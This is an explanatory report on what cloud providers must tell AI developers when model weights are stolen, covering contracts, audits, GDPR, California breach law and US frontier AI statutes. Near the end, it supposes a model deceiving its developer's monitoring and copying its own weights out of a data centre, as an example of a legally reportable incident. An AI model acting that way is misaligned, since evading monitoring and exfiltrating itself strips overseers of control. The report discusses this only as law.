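# What cloud providers must tell customers about breaches, and what customers can check, when the asset is an AI model

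## What can go wrong at a cloud provider, and what does a customer need to be told?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. The provider owns and runs the machines, and the customer pays for what it uses. Companies that develop artificial intelligence rent on a very large scale, because training and running a big model takes more chips than most of them own. Their model files then sit on machines that the provider administers. A developer can investigate a break-in to its own accounts, but if an intruder gets into the provider's systems, the developer has to wait for the provider to notice and tell it.

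### Who looks after what

Cloud providers call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS is responsible for the buildings, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer is responsible for whatever runs inside its virtual machine: the guest operating system and its security updates, the applications, and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies.

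That split applies to rented machines. With a managed storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage platform, while the customer remains responsible for its data, its choice of encryption options and the permissions that decide who can read what. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends the split to finished software such as hosted email, where the provider runs the whole application and the customer is responsible for its data, its list of users and the settings of its tenant (its own separate share of the service). An AI developer may well use all three kinds of service at once.

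Responsibility for the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and grant access to customers' resources, is hard to assign to either the provider or the customer alone. When an engineer decides to give a colleague access to a storage folder, the provider's software carries out that decision. Similarly, AWS makes customers responsible for permissions, but customers set them with AWS's tools. Whether a login is accepted as genuine can depend on a signing key, a secret that the identity system uses to mark login tokens as valid. Someone who steals that key may be able to forge tokens and bypass permissions that the customer set correctly.

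Customers can keep their encryption keys off the provider's infrastructure, sometimes with another company. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a policy brief on trust in the cloud from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes this practice, known as external key management. A customer that stores its keys with another company must trust that company to guard them. External key management also mainly protects stored files, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt a model before running it, which leaves the model readable in the provider's hardware.

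### What an AI developer keeps on rented machines

The most valuable asset a developer stores with a cloud provider is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers also store checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, any of which may be a working model, along with training data and source code. Some hold fine-tunes, versions of a model that a business customer has adapted with its own data, so a theft can harm a company that never dealt with the cloud provider. The research organisation RAND (2024) treats weights as the asset to defend first, partly because developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of it. A later RAND study adds algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are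 spread across an organisation.

Breach rules and practices developed largely around personal data, where the harm from theft grows with the number of records stolen. With model weights, the loss is total once a thief has one complete copy. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These are 2024 estimates for models now well out of date, but the large gap between the two costs matters more than the exact figures, because a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

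The owner of a stolen model cannot undo the theft. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but stolen model weights keep working on the thief's machines, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, even if the developer trains a better model. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks came to light because the files appeared in public, but a government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

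For breach notice, the most important difference is that no individual victim will report the theft of model weights. When card data is stolen, cardholders spot strange charges and complain, and fraud teams trace the complaints back to a breach. When weights are copied, the owner still has its copy, the service still runs, and no customer sees anything odd. The theft is discovered only if somebody finds traces of the copying.

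RAND notes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. This helps only the party watching the traffic.

### How much of this sits on other companies' machines

Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) use a great deal of computing capacity from other companies, going by their announcements. Anthropic (2026) trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and names Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. A month later, in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. It listed that deal alongside up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, another 5 from Google and Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a $50 billion infrastructure programme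 with Fluidstack. OpenAI (2025) committed $38 billion to AWS for clusters to serve ChatGPT and train its next models. In February 2026 Amazon announced that OpenAI would use a further 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

These arrangements probably don't all divide the work as AWS's general model does. A lab that takes over an entire data centre might run much more of the software itself than a lab that rents virtual machines. Anthropic did not say in its May announcement who administers the machines at Colossus 1, which is the first thing one would want to know in a breach.

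Anthropic warned investors about this exposure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, which it filed on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said that states, state-sponsored hackers or insiders could gain access to proprietary data, including information about its models. It also warned that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A provider that has to disclose a breach may therefore be a competitor of the customer whose model weights it was holding.

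### Two kinds of intrusion

In a customer-side compromise, the intruder comes in through the customer's own accounts, passwords or settings. In 2024, for example, intruders stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts data for other businesses, by logging in with stolen customer passwords. In a provider-side compromise, the intruder gets into systems that the provider runs and the customer can't see, as when the hacking group Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to read Microsoft customers' email in 2023.

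Most published figures cover break-ins on the customer's side. In its review of the second half of 2025, Google Cloud attributed 44.5% of initial break-ins to software flaws and 27.2% to weak or missing credentials. It also wrote that the attacks on third-party software had hit customers' environments without breaching Google Cloud's core infrastructure. This may well be right, but Google is reporting on itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

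An attacker can also cross from one side to the other. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed a container escape in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which is widely used to run AI work on Nvidia chips. A container isolates one program on a shared machine, and an escape lets code inside it reach the machine underneath. Brackett (2026), in *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, points out that a flaw in a shared component like this affects customers whichever provider they use. She also worries about newer clouds that specialise in AI, which may lack the mature security teams of the three biggest providers, and about developers so short of chips that they put speed of access ahead of security.

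How much the provider and the customer can each find out after an incident depends on logs, which record who accessed or changed what, and when. AWS's shared responsibility model does not specify who keeps which logs, but whoever runs a part of the system usually keeps the logs for it. The table shows the typical arrangement, though particular services and contracts will differ.

| Where the intruder acts | What the customer's logs can show | What only the provider can see |
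|---|---|---|
| Customer's account, with a stolen password | The login, its network address and the files requested, if the customer switched logging on and kept the results | Whether the same intruder tried other customers |
| Customer's virtual machine, through unpatched software | Activity in the guest operating system and applications | Traffic across the provider's wider network |
| Provider's identity system, with a forged token | Perhaps a login that looks valid | Use of the signing key, and tokens that the system never issued |
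| Provider's control plane | Changes made through the ordinary customer interface | Actions by the provider's staff and internal tools |
| Host machine or storage hardware | Usually nothing | Activity on the host, and physical access |

The customer can see less for itself further down the table. In the first two rows, a competent developer can do most of the investigation alone, but in the last row it may have no record that anything happened. Even the logs a customer does have deserve some caution, because the provider's systems generate many of them. Brackett lists logging among the foundational services of the cloud, and an intruder deep enough inside the provider might avoid leaving entries in the customer's logs or might alter them.

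### What a duty to give notice consists of

A provider with no duty to disclose a breach can keep quiet about it. Brackett cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 incident as an example of a company failing to acknowledge a problem properly or communicate openly with customers. Providers can also be quiet about flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. They do not comprehensively disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help. Microsoft and Google committed in 2024 to publish identifiers for such flaws, but only for those that they themselves rate as critical.

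Brackett concludes that AI developers can't demand transparency from their providers, but that may be too strong for the largest labs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports Anthropic's commitment to pay SpaceX's AI arm about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. A customer of that size can presumably ask for terms that a start-up queuing for chips can't.

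Contracts, statutes and government purchasing rules create duties to give notice. These duties differ in six features, and a gap in any of them can leave the customer uninformed.

1. Who owes the notice. This is less obvious than it sounds, because clouds nest inside one another. Brackett reports that Google arranged for CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, to deliver computing to OpenAI. If CoreWeave owed notice only to Google, news of an intrusion would have to pass through two companies before it reached OpenAI.
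2. Who receives it. A provider might have to tell a regulator, its investors, the individuals whose data it lost, or its customers. Telling one of them doesn't inform the others.
3. The trigger, the event that starts the clock. It could be a suspicion, a confirmed intrusion, or a finding that the intruder reached a particular customer.
4. The deadline, counted from the trigger.
5. The required content. "Unauthorised access to some customer data" tells a lab almost nothing. It needs to know which of its machines and storage the intruder could reach, between which dates and with what credential, and whether anyone read the files. It also needs to know which logs the provider checked and where those logs run out.
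6. The penalty for silence, which might be a fine, damages, a lost contract or nothing.

The event that starts a notification deadline often matters more than the deadline's length, though people tend to quote the length. Suppose an intruder enters a provider's systems on 1 March. Staff notice odd traffic on 20 March, confirm a break-in on 10 April, and establish on 5 May that the intruder had reached one lab's storage. If a three-day deadline runs from the first suspicion, the provider must tell the lab by 23 March. If it runs from the finding about that lab, the provider has until 8 May, which is 46 days later.

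### Notice, evidence and audit

A breach notice lets the customer respond by changing passwords, moving the model weights, or calling in investigators. But a customer that receives only a notice has to take the provider's word for what happened, including any reassurances.

Evidence means the logs, or copies of them, in a form the customer's own staff can search. With this evidence, a lab can test a claim such as "we found no sign of access to your files". It can check whether the provider recorded file access at all, because if it didn't, a search that finds no access doesn't show that the files were untouched.

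An audit is an inspection of the provider's premises, systems or records by the customer or someone acting for it. In practice, the customer mostly reads documents. AWS tells customers to use its control and compliance documentation for their own checks, and many providers supply an assurance report, in which an outside auditor assesses the provider's controls over a past period. These documents can help a lab choose a provider, but they are a poor way to find out whether someone read a particular storage folder at a particular time.

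A contract can grant any of these without the others, and delay can make a right to evidence useless. In the same intrusion, if the provider deletes its logs after 60 days and notice arrives on 8 May, the surviving logs go back only to 9 March, and those from the first eight days of the break-in are gone. The missing logs could cover the whole theft, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy across a one-gigabit connection.

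## What do cloud contracts promise about notice and audit?

A business that rents from a large cloud provider usually accepts a customer agreement, which covers payment, acceptable use and liability, and a data processing addendum, which covers how the provider handles data. The addendum normally contains the promise to report a breach. Providers wrote these addenda largely so that customers could comply with privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Privacy law protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, so an AI developer has to check whether the promise also covers a file of model weights.

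AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. AWS (2025) published an addendum on 5 December 2025 for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that only EU-based staff operate. A general addendum covers customers in AWS's other regions. Its notice wording is probably much the same as the European addendum's, because Law Insider's *Common use of Security Incident Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract clauses, has almost identical sentences from other AWS addenda.

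Microsoft covers most of its products with one addendum, which it has revised since the edition of 1 April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported that the edition of 22 May 2026 kept the 72-hour limit for breach notices, and Microsoft (2026) lists a November 2026 edition as the latest. Older editions still matter because a Microsoft customer keeps the terms that were current when it bought or renewed its subscription. AWS, by contrast, can change its customer agreement at any time by posting a new version.

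*What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026), a commentary for US school districts, compares Microsoft's addendum with Google Cloud's.

### One stolen file under each contract

Suppose an intruder gets into a provider's storage systems and copies a checkpoint that contains no personal data.

Microsoft's addendum classes this as a "Security Incident", which Microsoft has to report. A Security Incident is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of customer data, or to unauthorised access to it, while Microsoft is processing it. Microsoft defines customer data as "all data, including all text, sound, video, or image files, and software" that the customer provides through the online service, so the data doesn't have to be about people.

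The word "provides" makes it slightly unclear whether the definition covers weights trained on Azure, because the lab never uploads the finished weights. The training run produces them on Microsoft's machines. Saving a checkpoint to Azure storage probably counts as providing it through the service, but a careful lab would want the contract to mention results as well as uploads. The AWS customer agreement does this by including in "Your Content" "any computational results" that the customer derives by using the service.

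AWS's European addendum defines a security incident in almost the same way, but it defines customer data much more narrowly, as "the Personal Data that is uploaded to the Services". The stolen checkpoint isn't personal data, so that clause doesn't require AWS to report the theft.

The lab can't rely on the AWS customer agreement either, because it has no breach-notice clause. The agreement covers the weights as content, and in it AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help secure them. AWS also promises 30 days' notice of a price rise, 90 days' notice of an unfavourable change to its service levels, and 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function that the customer uses. It promises to tell customers about a government order for their content, where the law allows.

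AWS might well tell a big customer about the theft anyway, if only to keep the customer's business, and a statute or a separately negotiated contract could require it to. But a lab relying on these published terms couldn't show that AWS had broken a promise by not disclosing the theft.

If the same intruder also opens a folder of user conversations with people's names in them, AWS must report that access, so the lab at least learns that somebody got in. The report needn't mention the checkpoint, because AWS's duty is to supply information that helps the customer notify regulators and the people affected.

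AWS's wording also leaves a gap when an intruder reaches a machine that stores personal data but never opens the data. The intrusion goes too far to count as an "unsuccessful" incident, which AWS excludes from notice. But it doesn't meet the definition of a security incident either, because that requires harm or access to the personal data itself.

According to Sharp, Microsoft and Google have to report only breaches of their own security. That would exclude a theft by someone who logs in with a password stolen from the customer. Microsoft's definition covers "a breach of security" without specifying whose, so a customer could argue for a wider reading. Microsoft would probably resist, since its guidance page *GDPR Breach Notification* rules out monitoring or responding to incidents "within the customer's realm of responsibility". Sharp's comparison concerns pupils' records and doesn't settle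 how Google's addendum would apply to model weights.

| Term | AWS customer agreement, June 2026 | AWS European addendum, December 2025 | Microsoft addendum, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Anything the customer transfers, plus computed results | Personal data only | All data the customer provides |
| Event to report | No clause | Breach of AWS's security that harms or exposes customer data | Breach of security that harms or exposes customer data |
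| Trigger | No clause | AWS "becoming aware" | Microsoft "becomes aware" |
| Deadline | No clause | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay", with a 72-hour limit for core services |
| Content | No clause | What AWS "is able to disclose" | "Detailed information" |
| Does notice admit fault? | No clause | No | No |
| Stolen checkpoint with no personal data | No duty to report | No duty to report | Duty to report |

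### When the clock starts

Microsoft sets a 72-hour deadline for notice. Google's addendum has no fixed number of hours, according to Sharp, and neither does AWS's. Microsoft's deadline appears in an appendix of security measures that it applies only to its "Core Online Services" and to data from consulting and support work. A lab would need to check that the Azure services holding its weights count as core. For anything else, Microsoft promises only to give notice "promptly and without undue delay".

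The addendum doesn't specify when the 72 hours begin. In its guidance for Azure, Microsoft counts them from "the time we declared a breach". Sharp found a similar sentence on another Microsoft page and objects that Microsoft decides when to declare a breach, with no limit on how long it can take after detecting a problem.

A customer could reply that a guidance page isn't the contract, and that under the addendum the duty starts when Microsoft "becomes aware". This is a decent argument, but it may not help the customer much, because the duty depends on Microsoft becoming aware of a breach that led to access to customer data. Knowing that an intruder is somewhere in its network may not be enough.

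In the earlier example, an intruder enters on 1 March and the provider traces them to one lab's storage on 5 May. Even on the customer's reading, Microsoft could plausibly wait until 8 May to notify the customer, 68 days after the break-in. On Microsoft's reading, the notice could come even later if the formal declaration took longer.

Microsoft has to tell customers only about a breach, but under the same addendum a customer must promptly tell Microsoft about "any possible misuse of its accounts or authentication credentials". The customer therefore has to give warning much earlier, when it only suspects a problem. Providers do have a reason to wait, since warning every customer at the first odd login would set off a great many pointless investigations.

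Microsoft also allows itself to miss the 72-hour deadline if it believes that notifying one customer would increase the risk to others. Such a delay could be sensible while a flaw is unpatched, since news of it might reach other attackers. Sharp accepts this, but points out that Microsoft alone decides when the exception applies, that there is no maximum delay, and that Microsoft doesn't have to tell customers it is withholding information. The exception appears in the guidance but not in the addendum, so a customer could challenge it.

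The guidance also makes an exception for personal data that the thief can't read, for example because it is encrypted and Microsoft has confirmed that the keys are safe. If Microsoft treated weights the same way, it wouldn't report the theft of an encrypted checkpoint whose key was safe. The lab would still want to know, because the thief could keep the file and try to get the key later.

Subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customer data for Microsoft, can add to the delay. Microsoft accepts responsibility for their compliance and must bind them to at least its own level of data protection. But its duty to notify customers starts when Microsoft itself becomes aware of a breach, so the days a subprocessor spends investigating before it tells Microsoft probably don't count. PPC Land reports that since May 2026, Microsoft can give a new subprocessor for AI functions access to customer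 data after 30 days' notice instead of six months. Customers can switch off the new subprocessor until six months after the notice.

### What arrives, and where

Microsoft promises to investigate and to give the customer "detailed information". Its guidance describes a less detailed first message, which covers the nature of the breach, the approximate effect on users and any steps to limit the damage. If the investigation is still running, Microsoft adds next steps and a timetable. The approximate effect on users is close to meaningless when someone steals model weights, because the service carries on as before, although it is sensible to report after a break-in to a mail system.

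AWS promises to give customers the information about a breach that it "is able to disclose", given what it has and any limits such as confidentiality. Customers also agree that they are best placed to judge the likely consequences. A lab knows better than AWS what its model weights are worth, but it can't judge the consequences without knowing which files the intruder opened, and AWS may be the only party with a record of that.

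None of these notice clauses gives the customer a right to the underlying logs. Microsoft's appendix comes closest. Microsoft undertakes to keep a record of each security breach, including the period and the consequences. It also promises that it "logs, or enables Customer to log," access to systems that hold customer data, with the identity used, the time and whether the system granted access. Because of the "or," Microsoft can meet this commitment by offering a logging feature that the customer never switched on. The appendix sets no minimum time for keeping the logs, and it requires Microsoft's security staff to check them only once every six months, though Microsoft presumably watches its systems far more closely than that.

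Both companies choose how to deliver a notice and list email as one option. They also make the customer responsible for keeping its contact details up to date. Sharp gives the hypothetical example of a school district whose registered administrator left two years ago. Microsoft would meet its obligation by sending the notice to an address nobody reads. An AI company that has grown quickly could easily have the same problem, particularly if an engineer opened the original account.

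Both addenda also specify that a notice isn't an admission of fault or liability, and Sharp finds the same disclaimer in Google's. The disclaimer probably helps customers on balance, because a provider that feared every notice would become evidence against it would want to finish its investigation before sending one. But a lab seeking compensation has to prove fault separately, largely from records that the provider holds.

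### What a provider risks by keeping quiet

A lab could recover little under AWS's standard agreement, even if it could prove that AWS was at fault. The agreement excludes liability for "the value of your content", for lost profits, customers and opportunities, and for indirect losses generally. Those exclusions cover most of what a lab loses when somebody steals its model.

AWS also caps its remaining liability at the amount the customer paid, over the previous 12 months, for the services that gave rise to the claim. Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year with AWS, including $10 million on the storage service from which the thief copied the weights. AWS could argue that the cap is $10 million, and the lab would argue for a higher cap because the identity system or the rented processors also played a part. Either way, the cap applies only to losses, such as the cost of hiring investigators,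 that the agreement does not exclude. The European addendum leaves the rest of the agreement in force, so the same limits presumably apply to a claim that AWS sent a notice late.

For customers with accounts in the EU that contract with AWS's Luxembourg company, the exclusions and the cap don't protect AWS from liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which might well include deliberately hiding a breach. For all customers, the cap doesn't apply to liability that the law doesn't allow a company to limit.

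A claim would also rarely come before a judge, because most US customers must take disputes with AWS to binding arbitration, a private hearing with very limited court review. In some other countries, including Australia, Brazil and India, the parties also agree to keep the proceedings confidential. Other customers may therefore never hear about a dispute over a breach.

The agreement also makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whoever does it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. If an intruder used a forged login token, the activity could look like the customer's own. To avoid responsibility, the customer would have to show that AWS had breached the agreement, and the evidence would be in AWS's systems. Microsoft sets its liability limits in agreements separate from the data protection addendum.

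### The right to audit

Both providers want customers to read audit reports instead of inspecting systems themselves. Microsoft has outside auditors examine its systems, at least once a year where the relevant standard provides for audits. It chooses and pays the auditors, and it shares their reports under confidentiality restrictions. A customer can ask for its own audit only where those reports can't reasonably satisfy its audit requirements under data protection law. If someone steals an AI developer's checkpoint that contains no personal data, Microsoft must report the theft, but the developer may have no data protection law to cite when it asks to check Microsoft's account.

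A customer that qualifies must first agree with Microsoft on the audit's scope, timing, duration, evidence and fees. It must then use an independent, accredited audit firm, which works during business hours after reasonable notice. The customer pays for the firm and for the time of Microsoft's staff. Microsoft must open the relevant systems, facilities and documents to the auditor, and it can't use the negotiations to delay the audit unreasonably. If the auditor finds a material failure, Microsoft must fix it promptly.

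This right could let an auditor with access to the systems learn a good deal, but it is badly suited to an emergency because the provider may delete logs while the two sides are still discussing scope and fees. Microsoft also bars the auditor from other customers' data. If an intruder got into a shared identity system, the records of what happened could contain information about many customers. Microsoft would then have to filter those records before the auditor saw them, and the lab would have to trust the filtering.

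AWS gives customers less in its European addendum. A customer exercises its audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the audit it already commissions every year from security professionals it selects and pays. The customer can ask in writing for something different, and may terminate the agreement if AWS refuses. Leaving can be much harder for an AI lab than for a small business with a website, because a lab in the middle of a training run on thousands of AWS chips may have nowhere else to go. Banks can often get stronger audit rights because their regulators insist on them.

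### What a SOC 2 report can establish

The document customers most often receive is a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that accountants prepare under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a routine safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve every new administrator account. In a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year.

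Auditors do much of this testing by sampling. Suppose a provider created 10,000 administrator accounts in a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and checks each for a manager's approval. If staff skipped the approval one time in ten, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one account without it. If they skipped it just once all year, the chance falls to 0.25%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether people generally follow a rule, but it is very unlikely to catch a single event.

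An intruder who forges a login token never requests an administrator account, so the break-in doesn't appear in the list the auditor samples. The auditor could correctly conclude that managers approved every new account in a year when the intruder was reading customers' files.

A SOC report is also limited to the period it covers. In a statement accompanying one of its SOC reports, AWS (2024) confirmed that its controls were effective from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024, to a standard of "reasonable assurance". An intrusion in October 2024 would fall outside that period. Because reasonable assurance is less than certainty, the statement could be accurate even if a control had failed on a particular day during the period.

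A SOC 2 report may still show whether the provider records access to stored files, whether anyone reviews those records, and where the auditor found failures. After a breach, that would help a lab judge how much to trust a claim that the logs showed no access.

### What labs have negotiated for themselves

The biggest AI developers may negotiate their own contracts rather than accept standard terms. AWS wrote its European addendum to work with its customer agreement or any "other agreement" governing a customer's use of the service, so it expects some customers to have their own contracts. A lab committing billions of dollars could ask for a 24-hour deadline for breach notice, copies of the logs, or a definition of customer data that names weights and checkpoints.

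Outsiders can't tell from the standard terms what any lab has negotiated, but those terms help explain why so little is public. AWS treats "the nature, content and existence of any discussions or negotiations" with a customer as confidential, and it forbids customers to make public communications about the agreement. A lab whose own contract repeated those clauses couldn't publish its breach terms without permission. Announcements of Anthropic's and OpenAI's large computing deals focus on gigawatts, chips and dollars.

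A company that sells shares to the public in the US generally has to file its material contracts publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The company may black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that it treats as private. A filed hosting contract could therefore show the price and length of a deal but omit a notice deadline or an audit right. Unless a lab or its provider publishes those clauses, outsiders don't know how quickly the lab would hear about a breach or which logs it could demand.

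Microsoft's customers may at least have some minimum protections, because Microsoft makes the commitments in its addendum to all customers with an existing agreement, whichever product terms apply. The addendum overrides conflicting terms elsewhere in a customer's agreement. A lab that negotiated a shorter deadline would therefore need to word it carefully, so that Microsoft couldn't argue that the standard 72 hours took precedence.

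Sharp suggests that school districts ask Microsoft in writing how many hours may pass between an incident and its formal declaration, and how long Microsoft may withhold a notice to protect other customers. An AI developer could ask for both time limits as contract terms before it moves any weights. On AWS, it would first have to get the weights included in the definition of customer data.

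## Do breach notification laws cover stolen model weights?

Breach notification laws mostly protect people whose personal details a company holds, so they usually don't require a cloud provider to report stolen model weights. Several newer AI laws mention model weights, but they require the developer to report, and the three American ones cover a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

### California's breach law

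Every US state has a breach notification law. The oldest is California's, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, which applies to any business that owns or licenses computerised data containing personal information. If an unauthorised person acquires that information, or the business reasonably believes so, the business must tell the California residents affected. Under the text in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), if the information was encrypted, the business must tell them only if the intruder also got the key, or probably did.

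Since 1 January 2026, the business has had 30 calendar days from discovering the breach to tell those residents, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). The business can take longer if the police need the delay, or if it is still working out the scope of the breach and restoring its systems, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

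The duty that matters for cloud hosting is a separate one, which applies to companies that hold data for someone else. Such a company must tell the data's owner or licensee about a breach "immediately following discovery". Data Protection Report notes that the owner then has 30 days to tell the people affected. An AI developer would benefit from having this right to immediate notice for its weights, because it comes from a statute and doesn't depend on what the developer negotiated.

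Model weights fall outside California's breach notification law because they don't match anything on its list of what counts as personal information. The list covers a person's name combined with another detail, such as a Social Security number, driving licence number, bank account number with its access code, medical information or biometric data. It also covers a username or email address together with the password. A checkpoint is a long series of numbers with nobody's name attached.

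California's breach notification law doesn't even cover all user data. It probably doesn't apply if an intruder copies a chat in which a named user asks for a recipe, but it might if the user describes a medical diagnosis.

### The GDPR and the processor's duty

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which is much broader than California's list, so even a chat about a recipe counts if it can be linked to a person. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An intruder who reads a file of personal data therefore causes a breach even without copying it.

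The regulation divides the work between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A lab is normally the controller of its users' conversations, and the cloud provider that stores them is its processor. Three duties follow:

- Under Article 33(2), the processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach.
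- Under Article 33(1), the controller must notify its data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
- Under Article 34, the controller must tell the individuals themselves if the risk to them is high.

A cloud provider acting as a processor has no exemption for low-risk breaches. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that a processor needn't assess the risk before notifying the controller. The board also treats the controller as "aware" of the breach once the processor has told it, so in practice the controller's 72 hours start when the provider's notice arrives.

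These rules don't help when a stolen checkpoint contains no personal data. The GDPR's definition of a breach covers many things an intruder might do, but only to data that relates to people. This is probably why AWS promises notice only about personal data in its European addendum.

### Weights stored beside personal data

If an intruder copies a checkpoint along with a folder of European users' conversations, the GDPR, like AWS's addendum, requires the provider to report the loss of the conversations but not of the checkpoint. However, the lab's engineers know what else was in that storage area and can start asking about it.

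This protection depends on whether the intruder also happens to reach user data. A careful lab keeps its weights in separate storage that very few people can access, and keeps user data elsewhere. An intruder who accesses only the weight storage triggers no duty to notify under either law. Separate storage therefore weakens the lab's right to be told about a theft, though labs should not mix user data with weights just to get a legal notice.

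### Does a model contain the personal data it was trained on?

A lab could also argue that the weights are themselves personal data. Training adjusts the weights to predict text better, and the model may learn to reproduce a passage word for word if it is unusual or appears many times. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021, when they recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 by prompting it. The lab would argue that anyone who steals such a model has taken personal data, so the host must notify the lab under Article 33(2).

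Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores none, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. It accepted that a model's output can contain personal data. On this view, stealing the weights alone can't be a personal data breach.

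The EDPB took a different position in its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted that December. It found that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both tests cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A thief with the weights can run unlimited queries without the developer's filters, which makes both tests harder to pass.

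The EDPB's opinion carries more weight than Hamburg's paper because the EDPB represents data protection authorities across the EU, but it still gives a lab only a weak claim to be notified of a breach. The provider can't tell from the weights whether a model has memorised personal data such as phone numbers, so the lab would have to tell it in advance. Labs have good reason not to, because a model that contains personal data may expose them to requests from individuals to see or erase it. A lab that has told regulators its model is anonymous would also struggle to argue that its host should have reported a breach of personal data inside it.

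California accepted a version of the argument in 2024, when it amended its general consumer privacy law to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the state's breach notification law, section 1798.82, has its own list of what counts as personal information. A lab relying on that section would have to show that the stolen model had memorised something on that list, such as a named person's Social Security number.

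### Trade secret law

Trade secret law fits model weights much better than breach notification laws do. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An unreleased model easily meets the second condition. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, and anyone who uses or discloses it knowing how it was obtained. The owner can seek damages and a court order against further use. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive gives owners similar claims.

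The owner can bring these claims against the thief and anyone who knowingly uses the stolen copy. A host that negligently let an intruder in hasn't acquired the secret improperly, and neither law requires it to tell the owner about the theft. The American act gives the owner three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a lab that learns late may still be able to sue.

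### The American laws that name weights

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include accessing, modifying or exfiltrating (copying out) a frontier model's weights without authorisation. But California's SB 53 counts these events only if they result in "death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act has the same condition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), as does the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, a version from before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted Illinois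 law's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a complete frontier model from a cloud provider and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no incident to report under this part of any of the three laws. If the thief later uses the model to plan an attack in which people die, the developer would have to report it. But to do so, the developer would need to know about the theft and know that the stolen copy had contributed to the deaths, and it has no logs from the thief's machines, where the copy runs.

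The laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in damage to property, including intangible property. That damage has to come from something a frontier model does, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The loss of the model itself therefore doesn't count when a person copies the file. Under SB 53, a fall in the developer's share value doesn't count as property damage either, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

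All three definitions include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That part doesn't require an injury. A developer might therefore have to report straight away if a model tricked the developer's monitoring and copied its own weights out of a data centre, though oddly it wouldn't have to if a spy stole the same weights.

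Each law also has a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadline doesn't obviously cover a theft that has hurt nobody yet, because the theft must first qualify as a critical safety incident.

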